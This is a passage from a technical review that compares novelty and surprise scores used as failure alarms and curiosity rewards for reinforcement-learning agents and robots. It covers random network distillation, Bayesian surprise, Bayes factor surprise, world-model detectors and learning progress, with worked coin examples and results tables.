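If a and k are both 0.95, the score is 0.10, because the predictor correctly predicts that the target's output has hardly changed. If the target's output varies faster, so that k is only 0.2, the same prediction produces a score of 1.52. Standard distillation usually gives both networks the same design, so the target's output tends to vary in the ways that the predictor extrapolates well.

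With the random-wave target, a designer can choose a shorter bandwidth to lower k. Jeong and colleagues tested this mainly by measuring agents' performance, which is indirect evidence about novelty detection. On 18 offline reinforcement learning datasets from simulated walking and running, the average score was 82.5 with standard distillation and 87.8 with the random-wave target. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tried to make the novelty score more discriminating by using several random targets, and its method averaged 85.9 on the same data.

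Other tests of ordinary-sized networks give mixed results. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the standard method detects large changes in the state but barely detects small ones. On data from a simulated walker, however, *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* found that the score separated recorded actions from random or altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did. An earlier study had concluded that distillation could not do this. That study may have used a predictor with two fewer layers than the target, which would bring back Burda and colleagues' third source of error, but its published details do not make clear whether it did.

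### Distillation as a robot alarm

Robots that learn by imitating people provide a practical test. Their policies train on successful demonstrations, and a detector has to predict failures, usually without any examples of failure to learn from. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part system called FAIL-Detect. The first part turns the robot's observations, its planned actions or both into a single score. The second part uses successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of a run, equal to the average score at that moment plus a margin wide enough that a chosen share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. This procedure, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms on new runs under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

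In simulation and on real robots, Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including distillation applied to observations and planned actions together. Others estimated how probable an observation was, how smooth the planned movement was, or how inconsistent successive plans were. The scores that involved training a network were mostly effective, and the best was a new one called logpZO. It uses a network that maps familiar observations to Gaussian noise and tends to map unfamiliar ones far from the centre of that noise. The score is the squared distance from the centre.

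The robot tests included changes that were not necessarily harmful. In one, a robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only on white and grey ones. In another, it had to fold an initially crumpled towel next to a blue spatula it had never seen. It usually failed to fold the towel but could succeed. A detector of unfamiliar appearances cannot predict which of these runs will succeed.

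Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to solve this problem by combining two scores. Their detector, FIPER, raises the alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the robot's plans are also uncertain. (Velocity-field disagreement, described in the previous section, came later and was more accurate than distillation alone.)

For the first score, FIPER applies distillation to the features the policy extracts from camera images and other sensors. This lets the predictor train on a few successful runs. The features may leave out static and other irrelevant detail, but they may also omit something relevant. If the difference between a path and lava never mattered during training, the policy may represent both the same way, and distillation on its features would miss the lava. The predictor has six layers and the target four,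 so that the predictor can copy the target on familiar inputs.

For the second score, the policy generates a batch of plans for the next few movements. FIPER sorts the planned positions into bins and calculates their entropy at each future step. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the positions vary widely but fall into only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they are spread evenly over sixteen bins, the entropy is 4 bits. Entropy can therefore distinguish confusion from a choice between two good routes, which variance often cannot. FIPER sums each score over the last few steps so that a single strange image does not set off the alarm.

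Three of the five test tasks were simulated: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. In the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. Römer and colleagues varied conditions such as block size and the chair's starting position. They trained and calibrated the detectors on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 0.50.

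| Task | Distillation alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On the T-pushing task, distillation alone was only slightly better than guessing. Its average across tasks was close to logpZO's 0.69, whereas logpZO clearly won in FAIL-Detect. Distillation gave much earlier warnings than logpZO, on average after 18% of the maximum run length compared with 35%. Adding distillation to entropy raised the average by four percentage points, but most of that gain came from the chair task, which had only ten successful runs for training and calibration.

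### Requiring both scores or either one

Römer and colleagues also tested an alarm that fires if either score is high. They used three kinds of threshold. One stays constant throughout a run, and another is a band like FAIL-Detect's. The third, called "time-varying", is set separately for each moment so that a chosen share of successful runs would pass at that moment.

| Threshold | Alarm fires if | Failures caught | Successful runs left unflagged |
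|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying | Both scores are high | 91% | 65% |
| Time-varying | Either score is high | 100% | 5% |
| Band | Both scores are high | 72% | 84% |
| Band | Either score is high | 98% | 18% |
| Constant | Both scores are high | 59% | 87% |
| Constant | Either score is high | 93% | 43% |

The time-varying threshold gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning, and the main accuracy result of 0.78 was measured with it. But the mathematical limit on false alarms covers only the other two thresholds. A run that has a small chance of crossing the threshold at each moment has a much larger chance of crossing it at least once. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and window length using results on the same five tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

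If one run in twenty fails, a thousand runs would include 50 failures. At these rates, requiring both scores would catch about 46 of them and raise about 330 false alarms, while accepting either score would catch all 50 and raise about 900 false alarms. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday use, because many of the successful test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes.

Requiring both scores to be high is the wrong rule for an alarm that marks unchecked rewards. A robot confidently crossing lava would have a high distillation score but low entropy, so FIPER would not raise an alarm. Requiring only one high score would catch this case if the policy's features distinguished lava from ordinary ground, but in these tests that rule also flagged most of the successful runs.

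## Bayesian surprise: how much an observation changes beliefs

Random network distillation's score depends on how a situation looks, so it does not measure how well the agent knows a coin's odds. Bayesian surprise, like ordinary surprise, is computed from the outcome, but it measures how much the outcome changes the agent's beliefs rather than how improbable it was. After a thousand tosses, each outcome is still unpredictable, but it hardly changes what the agent believes about the coin.

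Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who considers several possible models M of the world and gives each a probability P(M), called the prior. When data D arrive, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the models that predicted D well and lowers the rest, which gives the posterior P(M | D). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

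Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

The logarithm counts how many times a model's probability has doubled, with halvings counting as negative. Itti and Baldi call one doubling a "wow". The sum averages these counts, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if the data leave all the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and both are equally likely. Tails proves that the coin is fair, so the probability of "fair" doubles from 1/2 to 1 and the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. Heads only raises the probability of "two-headed" from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 0.08 bits. Heads has a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, so the average is 0.31 bits. This average equals the mutual information between the outcome and the kind of coin. In general, mutual information is the Bayesian surprise an agent should expect on average before it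 acts, while the actual surprise depends on what it then observes.

Itti and Baldi point out that an extremely improbable outcome causes no Bayesian surprise if all the models assign it the same low probability. They count this as an advantage over outlier detectors, but it can be a serious fault in a safety alarm. If every model gives a coin one chance in a million of landing on its edge, that event carries about 20 bits of ordinary surprise but no Bayesian surprise, because it does not favour any model over another. An event that none of the agent's models anticipated may also cause no Bayesian surprise, and so fail to trigger the alarm.

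### Television snow and human eyes

Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, uses the example of television "snow". By Shannon's measure, snow is the most informative programme on television because every frame is extremely improbable, but it is also the most boring. When snow first appears, it differs greatly from the expected picture, and Baldi notes that it could be a sign of a storm, an earthquake or a military coup. Shannon information and Bayesian surprise are both high at that moment. A few seconds later, the viewer expects random pixels, and new frames don't change that belief. Bayesian surprise falls to practically zero, although every frame still carries as much Shannon information as before.

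This is how an alarm should respond to a new source of noise, provided the agent keeps learning and the models it considers include one in which the pixels are random.

Itti and Baldi tested whether people look at what is surprising in this sense. Eight people each watched some of 50 video clips of street scenes, television broadcasts and video games, while a camera recorded 10,192 rapid eye movements. A program computed the surprise at each place in the picture from simple features such as colour, orientation and motion. The eyes moved to places with above-average surprise 72% of the time, and 84% of the time when all four people watching a clip looked at the same place. Surprise predicted the eye movements better than five other measures, and scored nearly 20% higher than the next best, which was based on outliers.

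The program had no information about what the scenes meant, so the experiment provides little evidence about recognising danger. It does support the claim about noise, because a light that kept blinking remained an outlier but was surprising only briefly.

### Beliefs about a neural network's weights

The first toss of the coin of unknown bias moves the belief about its bias by 0.28 bits whichever way it lands, and a toss of the familiar coin moves it by 0.0007 bits, the same as the mutual information in each case. Baldi shows that the score falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. (His 2002 paper takes the divergence in the opposite direction, from posterior to prior, which gives 0.44 bits for the first toss. The two directions agree closely once the changes are small.)

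A neural network has too many weights for exact calculation. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use a Bayesian neural network as the world model, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. After every step, they calculate how one training update on the new transition would change these distributions. The divergence between the new and the old distributions is the agent's curiosity reward. For changes to the means, with a full update step, it is approximately:

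score = ½ Σ (standard deviation of the weight)² × (gradient)²

The gradient measures how strongly the outcome pushes on a weight. The result is in nats.

The formula shows why the score for noise falls as observations accumulate. Suppose a model of a fair coin has a single weight, the log-odds of heads. After n tosses, the variance of this weight is about 4/n, while the gradient is always +½ or −½. The score is therefore 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits, which matches the exact calculation. It falls because the variance shrinks with more tosses while the size of the gradient stays the same.

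Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks, such as getting a car out of a valley, in which the agent received a reward only when it succeeded. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents using VIME did much better. The experiments did not include a noisy TV.

VIME calculates each update without keeping it, and trains the network later on stored experience. An alarm with frozen beliefs could also calculate an update after every step and discard it, to measure how much the outcome would have changed those beliefs. VIME also divides each score by the median of recent scores. An alarm would have to fix that median at the end of training, for the same reason that a distillation alarm has to freeze the scaling of its inputs.

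### Beliefs about what?

The 0.0007 bits for the familiar coin measure how much a toss changes the agent's beliefs about the coin's bias. The agent also has a belief about which side lands up. It gives each side a probability of 1/2 before each toss and is certain after looking, so this belief changes by exactly 1 bit every time. Both quantities are Bayesian surprise, but only the surprise about the bias approaches zero as the agent sees more tosses.

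World models make Bayesian surprise easy to compute. Many of them compress each observation into a latent (hidden) state z, which they predict from the history and then correct when the observation arrives. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) uses the divergence between the corrected and predicted distributions over z as a curiosity reward. This takes far less computation than VIME's update for every transition, because the world model already produces both distributions.

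They argue that their score also avoids the noisy TV. The score equals a form of surprise minus the uncertainty about z that remains after the observation, so it should discourage the agent from seeking random states. But this argument fails for a coin, because one look removes all uncertainty about which side is up and leaves nothing to subtract.

The experiments by Mazzaglia and colleagues are more favourable. They included random versions of an image-prediction task and of Mountain Car, in which the agent must drive a car out of a valley. One of these versions had a component like a noisy TV. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that their agent was resilient to the randomness and explored such tasks more thoroughly than agents that used surprise about the model's parameters.

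One possible explanation is that the hidden state did not record the noise. Training rewards the model for reconstructing the observation from z and penalises it, with a weight β, for the same divergence that serves as the score. The model should record a random detail only if the improvement in reconstruction is worth the penalty. In a simple case, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the reconstruction loss assumes errors of variance s², and the model is otherwise perfect. The best trade-off then gives an average score of:

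½ log₂ (σ² / βs²) bits if σ² is greater than βs², and zero otherwise

With β = 1 and s = 0.1, the score is zero in the earlier example's quiet room, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the noisy room, where the standard deviation is 1, the score stays at 3.3 bits per step however long the agent trains. A latent-state score can therefore filter out small noise and still trigger alarms indefinitely on large noise, and the result depends on settings that engineers usually choose for other reasons.

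### Bayesian surprise on the four test cases

For the new state, suppose a door always opens onto the same room, but the agent does not yet know which of eight equally likely rooms it is.

| Situation | Beliefs about the process | Beliefs about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | 0.0007 bits per toss | 1 bit per toss |
| New coin of unknown bias | 0.28 bits on the first toss, then falling | 1 bit on the first toss |
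| New state with one fixed outcome | 3 bits on first contact | 3 bits on first contact |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | 0.0007 bits on the first toss after the swap | 1 bit on the first toss after the swap |

Surprise about the process gives the right response to the first three cases. The agent can measure the 3 bits for the door only after opening it, but it can calculate the expected value beforehand, because the expected value is the mutual information. A real network may also extrapolate too confidently, and its beliefs would then move much less than 3 bits.

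The swap is hard to detect because the agent's old belief is firm. If the agent keeps learning, the score per toss falls, because most tosses land heads and the agent comes to expect heads. After a thousand tosses of the loaded coin, the score averages about 0.0002 bits per toss.

Comparing beliefs across a whole batch of tosses works better. If the next 20 tosses include 18 heads, together they move the belief about the bias by 0.18 bits, compared with an average of 0.014 bits for 20 tosses of the original coin. A threshold chosen for batches of this coin could detect the change, but a general threshold of 0.2 bits, which would catch the new coin on its first toss, would miss the change. The response to a swap also weakens the longer an agent has watched the original coin. After ten thousand tosses instead of a thousand, the same batch would move the belief by only 0.018 bits.

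### Allowing for a sudden change

This slowness comes from assuming that the coin can never change. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, assume instead that at every step there is a small probability p that the world draws new parameters from the original prior. Their measure compares two predictions of the outcome y:

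Bayes factor surprise S = probability of y under the original prior / probability of y under the current belief

Under these assumptions, the correct new belief is a weighted average of two others. One adds the observation to everything learned so far, and the other discards the past and starts again from the new observation alone. The weight on starting again is:

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p)

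This weight is the probability that a change has just happened, so an operator can set a threshold with a clear meaning.

Suppose a door has opened onto the same room a thousand times and now opens onto a second room. The original prior gave each room a probability of 1/2, while the current belief gives the second room about 1/1,000, so S is about 500. If the chance of a change is one in a thousand per step, the probability that the door has changed is 33%, and it exceeds 99% if the second room appears again next time. Every throw of a familiar thousand-sided die has 10 bits of ordinary surprise, but S stays at about 1 because the prior and the current belief make nearly the same prediction.

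Detecting that a fair coin has been swapped for a loaded one still takes a run of tosses. Both the prior and the current belief give heads a probability of 1/2, so S is 1 on the first toss after the swap. Evidence then builds up because the fresh belief soon gives heads a higher probability. If 18 of 20 tosses are heads, the results are 263 times more probable under a change at the start of the run than under no change. For 27 heads in 30, the factor is about 8,500. This method is only slightly slower than a detector given the loading in advance, which needs about 19 tosses to reach a factor of a thousand. A long history with the old coin doesn't delay detection.

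Tracking this evidence exactly requires a separate belief for every moment when a change might have happened, so memory use grows with time. Liakoni and colleagues propose three approximations with limited memory that performed about as well as more computationally demanding methods in their simulations.

Bayes factor surprise cannot replace a novelty score. For the new coin and the new door, the agent's current belief is still the original prior, so S is exactly 1 and the alarm does not fire. Bayes factor surprise detects changes in familiar things, the case parameter surprise handles worst.

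### A world-model detector without a tuned threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector on DreamerV2, a world model whose hidden state z combines the current image with a memory of the agent's history. At each step, the detector obtains four distributions for z. One uses both the history and the image, one only the history, one only the image, and one neither. It then checks an inequality, in which "full" means the distribution that uses both:

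divergence of full from history only ≤ (divergence of full from neither) − (divergence of full from image only)

The left-hand side is Bayesian surprise about the hidden state, the kind that stays at 1 bit for every coin toss. The right-hand side measures how much the image would improve the model's belief if the model had no memory of what came before. In a familiar world, the history predicts most of what the image shows, so the left-hand side should be smaller, and the alarm fires when it is larger. The alarm also fires whenever the right-hand side is negative, which means that a belief based on the image alone is further from the model's full belief than a belief based on no information.

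Because the inequality replaces a threshold, engineers cannot adjust the alarm's sensitivity without changing the method. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is an approximation and not a strict guarantee. Kullback–Leibler divergences do not behave like ordinary distances, so the inequality may fail even when nothing is new.

In principle, the right-hand side also allows for some noise. Suppose that identifying the scene without any history takes 5 bits, and that the scene contains a coin toss. The history identifies the scene but not the result of the toss, so the left-hand side is 1 bit. A model that starts with neither history nor image gets all 6 bits from the image alone, so the right-hand side is 6 bits. The coin adds 1 bit to both sides, and the alarm does not go off.

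The margin remains 5 bits however much noise there is. Suppose the scene contains a screen of static and the model records 100 bits of it. The left-hand side is then 100 bits, and the right-hand side is 105 bits minus any difference between what the model infers from the image alone and what it infers from the image and the history together. A difference of more than 5 bits would set off the alarm. Whether this happens with a trained network needs to be tested experimentally. The swapped coin would not set off the alarm in any case, because each toss still adds 1 bit to both sides.

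#### Results against RIQN

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their method with RIQN, the detector by Danesh and Fern that measures how far each observation lies from samples drawn from an ensemble. The table gives false-positive rates in the unmodified versions of four Atari games.

| Game | Inequality | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.01 or less | 0.17 |
| Kangaroo | 0.01 or less | 0.39 |
| Freeway | 0.01 or less | 0.24 |
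| SeaQuest | 0.01 or less | 0.43 |

The inequality's false-alarm rate also stayed at 0.01 or less in simulated robot control and in a small grid world, where RIQN's reached 0.52. The inequality ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and about 1,300 times faster on the robot tasks. If these rates are per step, 0.01 would mean 360 false alarms an hour at ten steps a second, although 0.01 is an upper limit and the true rates could be far lower.

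The next table shows the average number of steps between when a change first became observable and when the alarm went off. The last column gives the area under the curve when the left-hand side of the inequality is used as a score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Change | Delay, inequality | Delay, RIQN | Area under the curve, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.9 | 0.99 or more |
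| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 46 | 157 | 0.95 |
| Boxing: one of the agent's arms stops working | 53 | 348 | 0.71 |
| Cartpole: the pole becomes much heavier | 49 | 5.8 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped: the joints become much stiffer | 113 | 103 | 0.51 |

The inequality detected changes fastest when the picture changed obviously. It was much slower when the picture looked normal and only the response to actions had changed, which is closer to the swapped coin. The score did no better than chance on the stiff joints. RIQN had a short delay on Cartpole, but its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that fires most of the time will catch any change quickly.

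The delays also depended on the world model. With a model based on a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, the delays in Freeway rose to between 3 and 13 steps, although false positives remained rare.

#### The back of the door

In another test, the researchers disabled the goal in a grid world and counted an alarm as correct only if it fired when the agent interacted with the disabled goal. The inequality's accuracy was 0.49 and RIQN's was 0.21. The inequality had been firing at other moments, such as when the agent saw the back of a door. During training, the agent had always walked through the door from left to right and had no reason to turn round. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, the inequality's accuracy rose to 0.91.

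Zollicoffer and colleagues describe such alarms as technically correct but not always what is intended. For a safety alarm, being technically correct matters more than matching the intent, because training had not covered the back of the door and an alarm cannot distinguish harmless unseen views from dangerous ones beforehand. A skilled agent follows a narrow path through its environment, so an alarm trained only on that path will also fire on ordinary things beside it. Engineers can avoid many of these alarms by letting the agent explore more widely before deployment.

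#### Noise in the tests

The robot tests used Gaussian noise only as the change to be detected. The agent's images became noisy after 30 steps of normal operation, so an alarm was correct. The detector usually detected strong noise within four steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe no normal environment with a strong source of randomness, such as a screen of static that the agent had watched throughout training.

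The low false-positive rates therefore show that the detector rarely raises false alarms in mostly predictable worlds, but not whether this would hold in front of a familiar noisy TV, where detectors that score surprise about the hidden state are most likely to fail. A direct test would train the world model with noisy images from the start and then count false alarms on the same noise.

### The missing threshold

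Choosing a threshold for Bayesian surprise is difficult because a value such as 0.2 bits does not correspond to any particular rate of false alarms. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write that the measure "lacks a clear probabilistic threshold" and becomes "stubborn" as data accumulate. Their example of this stubbornness is the discovery of the J particle, which had an unusually long life for its class. Physicists had already observed so many other particles that the discovery would hardly have changed their beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been low.

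If the agent's beliefs are frozen, engineers can use normal runs to set a threshold, as they do for other scores. If the agent keeps learning, the normal score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so a threshold that was right after a thousand observations will be about ten times too high after ten thousand.

Wang and colleagues replace Bayesian surprise with a measure of whether the system is still learning. They estimate the mutual information between inputs x and outputs y, which is how much knowing the input helps to predict the output. (This differs from the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which measures epistemic uncertainty.) Their score is the change in this estimate when m new observations join the n old ones. They prove that if the true mutual information stays the same, then under certain assumptions the change will lie, with probability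 at least 1 − ρ, in the range:

log((m + n)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(m + n)/(m + n)

An estimate outside this range sets off the alarm, and ρ limits the rate of false alarms. One assumption is that there are far fewer new observations than old ones.

They tested the measure on a simple rule, in which the output is the last digit of a whole-number input. The system first received 100 samples with inputs between 0 and 30.

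| What happened next | Mutual Information Surprise |
|---|---|
| Random inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Silent |
| The same familiar sample 100 times | Fires |
| New inputs with random outputs | Fires |
| Inputs far from any seen before, same rule | Fires |
| Outputs random at first, then following the rule | Fires |
| New inputs with a new range of outputs | Fires |

Ordinary and Bayesian surprise fluctuated or drifted in most of these tests without giving a clear signal. But several of the mutual-information responses in the table would be wrong for a safety alarm. The measure did not respond to new inputs when the old rule still applied, although nobody had checked what the agent should do there. It also fired when the system repeated one familiar observation, so a robot doing a routine job could set it off. If an agent tosses only one coin, the input never varies and cannot help predict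 the output, so the mutual information is zero before and after a swap and the alarm stays silent.

The measure did better at its intended job, managing what a system learns from. In a simulation, ten mobile sensors mapped pollution that spread with the wind while new sources appeared. Wang and colleagues used their alarm to decide when the sensors should explore more widely and when to separate old data from new. This reduced the map's average error by 24% to 76%, depending on how the sensors chose where to measure. The alarm needs at least two new observations to respond, so it could not warn a robot on its first step into lava.

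## Learning progress: whether the model is improving

Mutual Information Surprise tries to infer from a system's data whether the system is still learning. A more direct way is to compare the model's errors before and after it trains on new observations. Learning progress is the fall in prediction error between an earlier and a later version of the model:

learning progress = error of the earlier model − error of the later model

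The noise floor is the same for both versions, so it cancels out. If m is the average outcome and f_old and f_new are the two predictions, the expected progress in squared error is:

(m − f_old)² − (m − f_new)²

In a state the agent has mastered, both predictions are close to m, so progress is about zero. Progress is also about zero when the agent faces a screen of static and the model has learned to predict plain grey, although its errors remain large.

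### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

In his 1991 paper, Schmidhuber rewarded a curious agent whenever its confidence module, a network that estimates the model's usual error, lowered that estimate. The agent explored an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. Its model learned the rules up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve.

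*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) applies the idea to robots that learn as infants do. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner warn that a robot rewarded for prediction error might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce off. But they also find problems with existing measures of progress. Comparing the error just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance. Comparing the robot's average error now with its average a moment ago registers progress when the robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, because the error falls even though the robot has learned nothing.

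The method divides the possible situations and actions into regions and keeps a separate list of errors for each. Progress in a region is how much the average of its last 25 or so errors has fallen over the past 15 examples.

They tested this on a simulated robot that predicted its distance from a toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move randomly. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in a third range made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, and later on making it stand still. It consistently avoided making the toy move randomly, and it learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose actions at random.

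In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) adapted the measure to larger neural networks, for which storing many old versions takes too much memory. They keep a single older model, whose weights are a running average of past weights. With their settings, the average reaches back about 2,000 updates. The agent may give up on things that are hard but learnable if the comparison doesn't reach back far enough, and the score overestimates how much the agent can still learn if it reaches back too far.

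Their agent stood in a virtual room and turned to watch spheres that stayed still, moved back and forth, moved randomly or behaved like living things, for example by chasing each other. When the room held one sphere or pair of each type, the agent learned seven of the eight lifelike behaviours from fewer observations than all the other methods tested, including random network distillation and ensemble disagreement. However, the error bars cover only the best five of ten runs.

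### Predicting the previous model's error

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid storing an old model at all. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been:

1. The world model predicts the next observation. After the agent acts, the method calculates the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. A short queue stores this log error together with the observation and action.
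3. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the transitions collected so far, and the error network trains on the queue. The queue contains errors that the world model made before this update.
4. The score for a new step is the log error that the error network predicts minus the actual log error of the updated world model.

The method uses logarithms, so halving the error gives a score of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) whether the error started large or small.

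The obvious alternative is to run the old and new models on the same outcome and subtract the new error from the old, but a single difference is too noisy. Suppose training moves the predicted probability of heads for a fair coin from 0.6 to 0.55. The expected squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.2525, so the true progress is 0.0075. But the measured progress is −0.0425 if the next toss lands heads and +0.0575 if it lands tails, so measuring the improvement reliably requires averaging over many tosses.

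The error network averages the old model's errors, but the score takes the new model's error from a single outcome. This matters little for images, where the error is an average over thousands of pixels. For static on an 84-by-84 screen, the log error varies by only about 0.01 between frames. For a single measurement with Gaussian noise, the log error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the score would vary widely even in a familiar state.

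Hou and colleagues also prove a link to information gain, which is Bayesian surprise about the model's parameters. For n observations, an idealized version of the score satisfies:

score ≥ (2/n) × information gain

Under a further condition, the score is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and Gaussian, and that the data affect beliefs about the parameters only through the mean squared error. In the starting model, the noise has the same variance everywhere, whereas a noisy TV is far noisier than its surroundings. Hou and colleagues say the method is difficult to analyse without the Gaussian assumption, and they rely on experiments instead.

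The idealized score also averages over all the parameter settings that seemed possible before the data arrived, while the error network averages the recent errors of one earlier model. Because the result is only a lower bound, a high score does not guarantee that the agent has learned much.

### Results with and without noise

Hou and colleagues repeated the test with handwritten digits, in which one digit has a fixed successor and another has a random one. Their score settled near zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping agents, which subtract predicted noise from the error, took about 400 steps to do the same and gave higher rewards for the random pairs until then. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those already seen in the same episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random pairs.

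They then measured exploration in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Learning progress reached more places than the other methods when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the method based on dissimilar observations was slightly ahead, with 1,276 places against about 1,269.

In a version of Mountain Car, the agent could trigger random observations with an extra action. The table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds the agent explored with each method, averaged over five runs.

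| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agents | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but ensembles explored considerably more without noise. With noise, learning progress led ensembles by six percentage points, but its result had a margin of ±14.6 points, so it is uncertain which method did better.

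Learning progress also gave the best results in four of six Atari comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress score gradually fell as the agent finished exploring the places it knew, and rose sharply when it reached an unseen region. In a small maze with deadly lava, where too much curiosity can lead the agent into the lava, an agent rewarded for learning progress did about as well as one rewarded for prediction errors in features related to its own actions.

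### Whether people follow their progress

Hou and colleagues took their inspiration from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 382 people guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked. The preferences of three monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of the fourth were random. After some practice, participants made 250 guesses, choosing which family to guess about each time.

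For more than 70% of the participants analysed, the best-fitting model of their choices included both their recent success and the change in it. Participants who mainly followed their progress were more likely to learn all three rules (64%) than those who mainly sought out difficult families (35%).

Half the participants were told to learn as much as possible, and they made 36.9% of their guesses on the random family, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The other half made only 23.4% of their guesses there. Sensitivity to progress therefore did not keep people from wasting time on noise, especially when they were trying hard to learn.

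Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found a more persistent attraction to randomness. Their 57 participants clicked through a network of images to find goals worth two, three or four Swiss francs. One choice led into a group of 50 images where most clicks brought up another of the 50 at random. Participants who had found only the two-franc goal kept exploring this group in later rounds. Some of those who had found the four-franc goal did so too, although they could not earn more by searching.

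A model that sought rarely visited images fitted these choices better than models that sought surprise or information gain, which the researchers take to include measures of learning progress. Novelty and progress may both matter. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 children playing a touchscreen game preferred activities that offered more of each.

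### Learning progress on the four test cases

Measuring learning progress requires comparing at least two versions of the model, so the table assumes that the agent keeps learning. Each score is the expected drop in squared error when the model starts by predicting 0.5 for each coin.

| Situation | Learning progress |
|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | About zero |
| New coin of unknown bias | None at the first toss; eventually 0.16 in total if it lands heads 90% of the time, but none if it is fair |
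| New state with one fixed outcome | None on first contact; positive on a later visit if the first prediction was wrong |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | None at the first toss; about 0.03 in total after a hundred |

Learning progress causes no false alarms on the familiar coin, but the other three cases show why it makes a poor first warning. At the first contact with lava, the agent has no earlier prediction error there to compare with the new one. A new coin that turns out to be fair never produces lasting progress, because the agent's initial 50/50 forecast was already correct. The agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias falls from 0.28 bits to almost nothing, but its prediction error does not fall.

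An agent can sometimes predict progress in places it has never visited. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world where red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn and blue boxes contain white noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent can learn to open the next red one. It can then predict progress before seeing the outcome, but only for things that resemble earlier opportunities to learn. An alarm based on predicted progress would not help with lava that resembled nothing the agent had seen, and it would miss a danger inside a blue box.

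Swapping the fair coin for the loaded one produces progress because the loaded coin is easier to predict. If the agent learns from its whole record of a thousand old tosses and a hundred new ones, its expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.22. In the opposite swap, a fair coin replaces a familiar coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the expected error rises from 0.09 to 0.41. Progress measured over time is then −0.32, so an alarm that fires only on positive scores would miss the change.

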